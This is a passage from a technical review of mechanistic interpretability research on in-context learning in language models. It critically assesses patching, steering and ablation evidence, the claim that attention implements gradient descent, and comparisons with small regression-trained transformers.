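Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that the model both copies from the prompt and infers the graph's structure. They gave Llama-3.1-8B walks on a grid and on a ring. When a prompt mixed the two equally, both shapes appeared in the activations, in perpendicular subspaces. They argue that copying alone would produce a single blend, but they did not test this by running a neighbour-mixing model on two graphs.

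The patching experiment took the activation at the last word of a grid prompt and inserted it at the last word of a ring prompt that ended in the same word. This moved the model's preference from ring neighbours towards grid neighbours, 60% of the way at layer 16 and 99% of the way at layer 30. In the late layers, the activation at the last word therefore determines which graph the answer follows. This is expected under either explanation, because by then the activation may already contain the next words that an induction head has copied.

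Kowalyshyn and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking at neighbours that had never appeared next to the current word in the ring prompt. The inserted activation favoured these too from layer 26 on. But the activation came from a grid prompt of 1,400 words, which almost certainly contained those pairs many times, so an induction head could have copied them there before the researchers moved the activation.

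Their steering experiment avoids this problem. They calculated the average difference between activations on grid and ring prompts, then added five times this difference to the activations on new ring prompts. The model's preference moved 45% of the way towards the grid, while vectors from random noise or shuffled labels moved it by less than 2%. This is the best evidence in the study for a general signal that distinguishes the graphs, although the signal was much less effective for pairs the ring prompt had not shown.

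Some of the other evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The model needed more context for the grid than for the ring, which Kowalyshyn and colleagues attribute to a bias against complex structures. But the grid has 24 connections and the ring has 16, so a walk on the ring repeats its pairs sooner and gives an induction head more to copy. The researchers also report that the shape and the accuracy developed together, but their measure of the distance between neighbours, which should fall as the shape forms, rose from 0.785 to 0.828.

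A cleaner test would leave one of the grid's connections out of the walk. If the model still treated the two words joined by that connection as neighbours, it could not have copied the pair from the prompt.

#### Using the shape later

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that has inferred the grid can also use it for other tasks, as it should be able to. The tests used grids and straight lines, with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B. The models reliably continued a walk when it appeared in their own reply. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to name the next word in their reply, although the shape in their activations was just as clear.

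Copying can explain this difference. In the first case, the last token is the current word of the walk, which an induction head can look up. In the second, formatting tokens separate the walk from the reply, so the last token is not a word from the graph.

Lepori and colleagues then followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as moving two steps down the grid, and asked the models to apply it to a new word. Accuracy reached only about 40% on the 4 × 4 grid. For a rule of one step down, naming a random neighbour would score 33%. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so they could learn the rule itself. The words' activations also reflected the grid less accurately in the examples than during the walk.

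Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Because these models can write out intermediate steps, their results don't directly show whether the shape in their activations is useful. Newer models may do better.

These studies suggest that the models trace the graph mainly by copying. The shape may also make a smaller contribution of its own, but the studies could not isolate it because every intervention on the shape also changed information about individual words.

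### Limits of patching and ablation

Interventions can also mislead, partly because they may create activations that never occur in normal use. Suppose the activations for two prompts differ only along a direction u, which later layers ignore. A component along another direction, v, would change the answer, but it is zero for both prompts. The first prompt's activation is (u, v) = (0, 0) and the second's is (1, 0). If a researcher replaces the first activation's component along the diagonal between u and v with the second's, (0, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5). The answer changes because v is now 0.5, although v played no part in either original answer.

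Emneby and colleagues cite earlier work on this danger and limit it by inserting only values that another prompt produced. This doesn't remove the danger entirely. In the example, the value along the diagonal also came from a real prompt, but the resulting activation did not. DAS is more exposed than ridge regression because it searches for any direction that changes the output. The researchers fitted the ridge probes only to predict, so it is reassuring that these probes point in a similar direction to the one DAS found.

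Steering carries a similar risk if the added vector is large. In the experiment by Kowalyshyn and colleagues, adding the average difference between the graphs moved the preference only 9% of the way. Moving it 45% of the way required adding five times that difference, which may have pushed the activations outside their usual range. Replacing a whole activation avoids this problem at that position, but the new activation may still conflict with the rest of the prompt.

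Backup components cause the opposite error. Because other heads may compensate for a disabled one, a small drop after an ablation can hide a large normal contribution. Some of the accuracy that remained after Arditi removed four induction heads may therefore have come from heads that normally contribute less. Removing many heads at once leaves fewer replacements, but it also makes general damage more likely, as Bajaj and colleagues found when they removed 100 random heads.

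The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the head's output. Suppose one number in that output is 10 for some prompts and 11 for others. Replacing it with the average, 10.5, removes the difference between the prompts and changes the number by only 0.5. Replacing it with zero also removes a constant of about 10 that later layers may rely on. But Gao and Gao found that using averages over ordinary text disrupted their models, whichever heads they kept.

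Arditi ablated the previous-token heads by setting their outputs to zero, which removes any constant part of the output along with the information about the previous word. Removing random heads had only a small effect, which suggests that zeros alone don't ruin performance, but previous-token heads may have larger constant outputs than random ones. Repeating the ablation with each head's average output over other random walks, instead of zeros, would show how much of the fall to 0.30 came from losing information about the previous word.

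## How far the findings on small models hold for language models

The small regression models appear to transform the inputs, join each one to its label, fit a rule to the pairs and, when there are several possible representations, choose among them. Researchers have found something comparable to each of these parts in language models, but some of the matches are much closer than others:

| Part | Small regression models | Language models | Strength of the match |
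|---|---|---|---|
| Transforming inputs early | Probes find Φ(x) by about layer 5 of 12 | Heads in layers 10 to 23 of Qwen3-4B's 36 write the class of each sentence | Fair. The inputs come first in both cases, but nobody knows which Φ a language model ought to compute. |
| Joining input to label | Probes find Φ(x) at the label token by layer 5 or 6 | Label tokens hold the class of the sentence before them | The closest match. The evidence is better for language models, where patching this information changes the answer. |
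| Learning in later layers | The upper layers approximate ridge regression | Heads in the upper layers copy the labels whose class matches the query | Weak. Both steps come late, but looking up a label is not the same as fitting coefficients. |
| Selecting among candidates | The weights of the candidate functions become readable at layer 10 | Activations move towards the right task's vector as demonstrations accumulate | Fair. The pattern is similar, but researchers have tested such mixtures by intervention only in small models. |

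The order of the parts is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks, because language models also process inputs in earlier layers and answers in later ones when the prompt contains no demonstrations. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters which month comes a given number of months after another. Shifting the activation of the starting month towards a different month changed the answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, while shifting the last token's activation towards a different answer worked mainly in the last third.

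### The claim that language models run gradient descent

The third row of the table is the most disputed. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that a language model in effect fine-tunes itself on its demonstrations, although its weights stay fixed. (Fine-tuning is further training by gradient descent.)

Their argument starts with a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W₀. Gradient descent on some examples x₁, x₂ and so on changes this matrix by ΔW, a sum of products of each example with an error signal eⱼ. The layer's output becomes

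(W₀ + ΔW)x = W₀x + Σⱼ eⱼ(xⱼ · x).

The last term has the form of linear attention, with the examples as keys, the error signals as values and x as the query. Dai and colleagues use the equation in reverse to argue that, without the softmax, attention to the demonstrations has the same effect as a change in the weights. They therefore call the attention values "meta-gradients".

However, the equation holds for any keys and values, including those of a model with random weights. The sum is gradient descent on a particular loss only if the values are the error signals for that loss, and the derivation doesn't show that they are.

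A single step of gradient descent is also hard to tell apart from a lookup. If gradient descent starts from w = 0 with a step size of 1, its prediction after one step is Σⱼ yⱼ(xⱼ · x). A lookup that weights each label by how well its input matches the query gives the same result. For the demonstrations (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → 3 and the query (2, 1), both give 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7. They differ from the second step, when gradient descent compares its first predictions with the labels and corrects the errors. Evidence of such a correction would therefore be more informative than a resemblance between attention and a single update.

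Dai and colleagues tested two language models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification datasets. They compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. The fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices and went through the examples once, in the same order as in the prompt. Prompting also corrected 86% of the queries that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model, and 89% in the larger one. The two methods changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.19 and 0.23, compared with about zero for random changes.

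The overlap in correct answers partly reflects the much higher accuracy of prompting in general. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model with demonstrations correctly answered 92.7% of all queries and 91.8% of the queries that fine-tuning had corrected. The overlap was more notable on reviews with five levels of sentiment, at 67% compared with an overall accuracy of 45%.

### Objections to the claim

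Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on untrained models, which can't learn from demonstrations. Over five datasets, the similarity of the changes in attention outputs averaged about 0.09 for both the trained model and a completely untrained one, so this similarity can't be evidence of a learned algorithm. A second measure, based on changes in attention scores, was higher for the trained model (about 0.22, versus 0.15 for the untrained one). The paper's summary that untrained models score at least as well therefore applies mainly to the first measure.

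Part of the original similarity also arose because Dai and colleagues scaled the activations to length one before subtracting them, which leaves some of the starting activation in both differences. Deutch and colleagues show that two large, unrelated random changes can then have a similarity of 0.25. Without the scaling, the average similarity for the smaller model fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

Another problem with comparing prompting to fine-tuning is that when a model reads a prompt, each layer depends only on the layers below it, whereas in fine-tuning the gradient for a layer also depends on the layers above. Deutch and colleagues tried a version of fine-tuning without the dependence on higher layers, in which each layer learns separately to predict the next token from its own output. It resembled prompting more closely, but the similarities were still low, averaging 0.17 for attention outputs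 and 0.34 for attention scores, compared with 0.10 and 0.27 for ordinary fine-tuning.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object to using small models as evidence about language models. The small models train only on regression prompts, so their training directly rewards learning from demonstrations, whereas language models train on ordinary text. The fact that weights implementing gradient descent exist, or that specialised training finds them, doesn't show that a language model has them.

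Some of their other objections are less convincing. They point out that the key and query matrices in LLaMA-7B are far denser than those in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, where more than 99.99% of the entries would be zero at that model size. But rotating the coordinates of the residual stream would fill the construction's matrices with nonzero numbers without changing what the layer computes.

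The order of the demonstrations is a better test. A gradient step on all the demonstrations together gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA-7B's predictions about news topics changed when Shen and colleagues rearranged eight demonstrations in the prompt. Reordering the examples changed the predictions more in the prompt than in fine-tuning with two common variants of gradient descent. These results rule out an exact equivalence, but heads that favour recent demonstrations could still take an approximate gradient step. Gao and Gao found such a preference in Qwen3-4B.

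Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on up to eight demonstrations, with 200 passes over them, and compared the ten most likely next tokens from the fine-tuned and prompted models. The predictions from two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders overlapped more with each other than with those of the fine-tuned models. But predictions from models fine-tuned with different learning rates or training times also usually overlapped little, so low overlap does not by itself show that in-context learning differs from gradient descent.

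Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis for language models. The evidence for it is weak, since the similarity of attention outputs doesn't distinguish trained models from untrained ones. These objections don't affect the results on small models, in which gradient descent would adjust the coefficients w of a small rule held in the activations, whereas Dai and colleagues claim that a language model in effect adjusts its own weight matrices.

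### Prompting compared with regression on the same data

If a language model runs a general learning algorithm, it should learn whatever a simple algorithm can learn from the same examples. Li, Hou and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 models with three text classification datasets in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (2024). In one version they replaced the labels with arbitrary words, and in the other they kept the labels but replaced words in the input text according to a fixed rule, so that "good" might always become "lamp".

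With enough demonstrations, the 70-billion-parameter model learned the arbitrary labels, and its average F1 score, which balances false positives and false negatives, was above 80%. With altered inputs, its score stayed near or below the 41% expected from guessing, however many demonstrations it received. Logistic regression on word counts scored about 50% with the same examples, so the task was learnable, but only barely.

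Li and colleagues take the failure on altered text as evidence against a learning algorithm. The results on regression models suggest that it counts against an algorithm that works on the raw words, but not against one that works on stored representations of them. If someone scrambled the inputs to the transformer of Guo and colleagues, its lower layers would compute Φ of the wrong vectors and its predictions would fail, even though its upper layers can learn.

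A second experiment removed the need to generalise. The prompt paired each class name with a random word, and the query always repeated a pair from the prompt. Linear regression on the word vectors solved this almost perfectly. Llama 2 70B scored over 92% on tasks with few classes but only 59.8% on DBpedia, which has many more. Li and colleagues also report that the two methods' scores on DBpedia were uncorrelated across 500 random pairings. The lack of correlation adds little evidence, because regression averaged 99.9% and its scores barely varied.

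They themselves propose that the model combines tasks it already knows, such as judging the sentiment and then renaming the result. Pairings that made sense were easier to learn. On DBpedia, the model scored 95.8% when each class name was paired with a synonym. When the model did well on a renaming by itself, it also tended to do better on reviews with those renamed labels (correlations of 0.34 to 0.42). This fits the label lookup in Qwen3-4B, where a familiar class leads to an arbitrary label.

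Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, dispute the result on altered inputs. They report that newer models do learn under similar conditions, and suspect that Llama 2 failed because it has difficulty with long prompts. In their main experiments, they asked Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict university admission chances, insurance costs and used car prices from up to three features. One version of the prompt named the features, another called them "Feature 1" and so on, and a third kept the names but replaced the outputs in the examples with random numbers.

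The models predicted worst when the outputs in the examples were random, and adding more of these examples made the predictions worse, so the models do use the outputs they are shown. With ten examples, naming the features helped considerably, and the language models then generally beat ridge regression. With 100 examples, the names hardly mattered and all the methods performed about equally well. Nafar and colleagues conclude that the models combine stored knowledge with learning from the examples, and that they rely more on learning when given more examples.

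An error similar to ridge regression's doesn't mean that the models carry out ridge regression, which ignores the order of the examples. When Nafar and colleagues sorted the examples by output, the models' accuracy fell, especially with 100 examples. Predictions rose when the outputs were in ascending order and fell when they were in descending order, as if the models were partly continuing a sequence. Even the prompts without names may not isolate learning, because the researchers suspect that the models recognised some of the numbers from their training data.

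### Inside language models that work with numbers

Nafar and colleagues studied only the models' answers, not their activations. They left out smaller models such as Mistral 7B because these performed too poorly at regression. That poor performance makes regression an awkward task for interpretability research. Researchers who have intervened on language models as they work with numbers have used simpler tasks.

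Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", where the model has to add 1 to the usual sum and answer 7. They patched paths between attention heads in Gemma-2 9B to trace this extra step. At each answer in the demonstrations, some heads read from the preceding equals sign, where the model has presumably already computed the usual sum. Ye and colleagues propose that these heads record the mismatch between the expected answer and the one given. At the last equals sign, a second set of heads reads from the earlier answers and adds the extra 1.

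With 16 demonstrations, the model was right 86% of the time. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six heads in the second set with those the heads produce on ordinary addition, accuracy fell to 0% and the model did ordinary addition perfectly. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference. The researchers found the same general circuit in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, although the signals for its final stage were weaker in Mistral.

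A record of the mismatch would resemble the error term in gradient descent more than a label lookup does. But patching shows only which heads pass information to which, and the content of that information is still a hypothesis. There is also no sign of repeated correction. The heads' combined output amounts to adding one, though no head simply adds a number. For a digit x, one head makes x + 1 more likely, another makes x − 1 less likely, and a third makes all digits above x more likely.

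*Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B* (Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences in which the differences between numbers repeat but the numbers don't. One example contains 411, 417, 409 early on and ends with 444, 450. The last difference is 6, and the earlier difference of 6 was followed by −8, so the next number is 442.

The model's average error was 4.27, and Chowdhury and colleagues call its performance strong because its predictions explained 99.6% of the variance. But the differences lie between −9 and 9, so repeating the last number would give an average error of about 5. It would also explain nearly all the variance, since the numbers range from 0 to 999. Neither figure measures how often the model found the right difference.

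The patching experiment is more informative. The researchers ran the model on a sequence that repeated the number 100 and inserted activations from a patterned sequence, one earlier position at a time. They also supplied the last token's attention queries from the patterned sequence so that it would attend to the right position. Inserting the activation at the number that follows the matching difference (409 in the example) made the model more likely to predict 100 plus the difference, from about layer 14 of 32 onwards. The model can therefore retrieve a difference and add it to a new number. The test used 100 sequences that the model had predicted exactly, so it shows how the model succeeds but doesn't measure how reliably it does so.

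Probes also recovered the difference at that position from about layer 7 onward, so information about the previous number had already reached it by then. This resembles the copying step in the dynamical-system models, where each position gathers earlier states before the model learns from them. The next step is closer to an induction head than to regression, because the model reuses one stored difference instead of fitting a rule to many examples.

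It may also be hard to find fitted coefficients in a language model even if they exist. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* reports that linear probes could recover the coefficients of a linear relationship within a single table, but that one probe did not work across tables, apparently because TabPFN encodes the coefficients differently for each table. The final answer is easier to recover with a probe. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) reports that probes on the last token of a time series accurately predicted the number a language model would write, before it had produced any digits. This result does not show how the model calculated the number.

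### Differences that limit the comparison

A small regression model is trained on one family of tasks, so all of its layers can specialise in that family. A language model has to use the same layers for many tasks, and it can often recall an answer, such as the capital of Peru, instead of fitting a function to the examples in the prompt.

The format of the data also changes what copying requires. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a vector with 20 entries occupies one position and its label always comes next, so a head can copy from a fixed distance. In text, the same 20 numbers would take at least 20 tokens, and sentences vary in length. This may be why about twenty heads in Qwen3-4B gather the class of a sentence from its words, while the construction for regression needs only one.

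Regression also has a known best predictor to compare a model with, but no such formula exists for judging the sentiment of a film review. We therefore can't tell from a language model's error on sentiment whether the model is close to an optimum, let alone which procedure it follows.

Language models are also much larger. An 8-billion-parameter model has more than 800 times as many parameters as the transformer of Garg and colleagues, and Llama 2 70B has 80 layers, compared with 12 in theirs. More attention heads allow more redundancy, which makes it harder to find a component whose removal has a clear effect.

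Small transformers and language models both seem to learn procedures that depend on familiar data. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia language models of different sizes, at different stages of training, on patterns of random tokens. The models could continue patterns they are very unlikely to have memorised, but they did worse when the tokens were rare. An exact copying rule would work equally well for any token. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is more than memorisation but less than a symbolic algorithm. Small transformers trained on regression fail in a similar way when inputs or labels go beyond the range of their training data.

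### Which language models researchers have tested

The largest models in which researchers have intervened to study these mechanisms seem to have about 70 billion parameters. Todd and colleagues studied function vectors in Llama 2 70B, and *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies attention heads in Llama 3.1 70B that affect the model's inferences from context. Gao and Gao's account of label lookup is the most detailed, but it comes mainly from models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

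Some work on fairly large models is only correlational. In *Counting Hypothesis*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) propose that a model adds up the contexts its demonstrations have in common, such as geography in pairs of cities and countries. They looked for shared components in the activations of six models, including OLMo-2 32B, but the similarities they report don't show that the models use these components.

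Gemma 4 12B and Ministral 3 8B are among the newest models tested this way. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) gives them up to 32 demonstrations of a task on a hidden graph and erases the part of the activations that represents the graph. This extends the work on grids of words to more recent models, but not to larger ones.

Several of the models are instruction-tuned. Bajaj and colleagues removed induction heads from instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen, and Wang and colleagues included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in their study of function vectors. Gao and Gao found that the lookup heads still mattered after instruction tuning.

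There is much less evidence on reasoning models. Lepori and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on hidden graphs but could only measure their answers, because outside researchers can't patch the activations of closed models. In a reasoning model, each new token can use the intermediate steps written before it. Such a model could recognise the task in one sentence and work out the rule in the next, going through all its layers again for every token. We could then infer less from the order of the layers about the order in which the model solves the problem.
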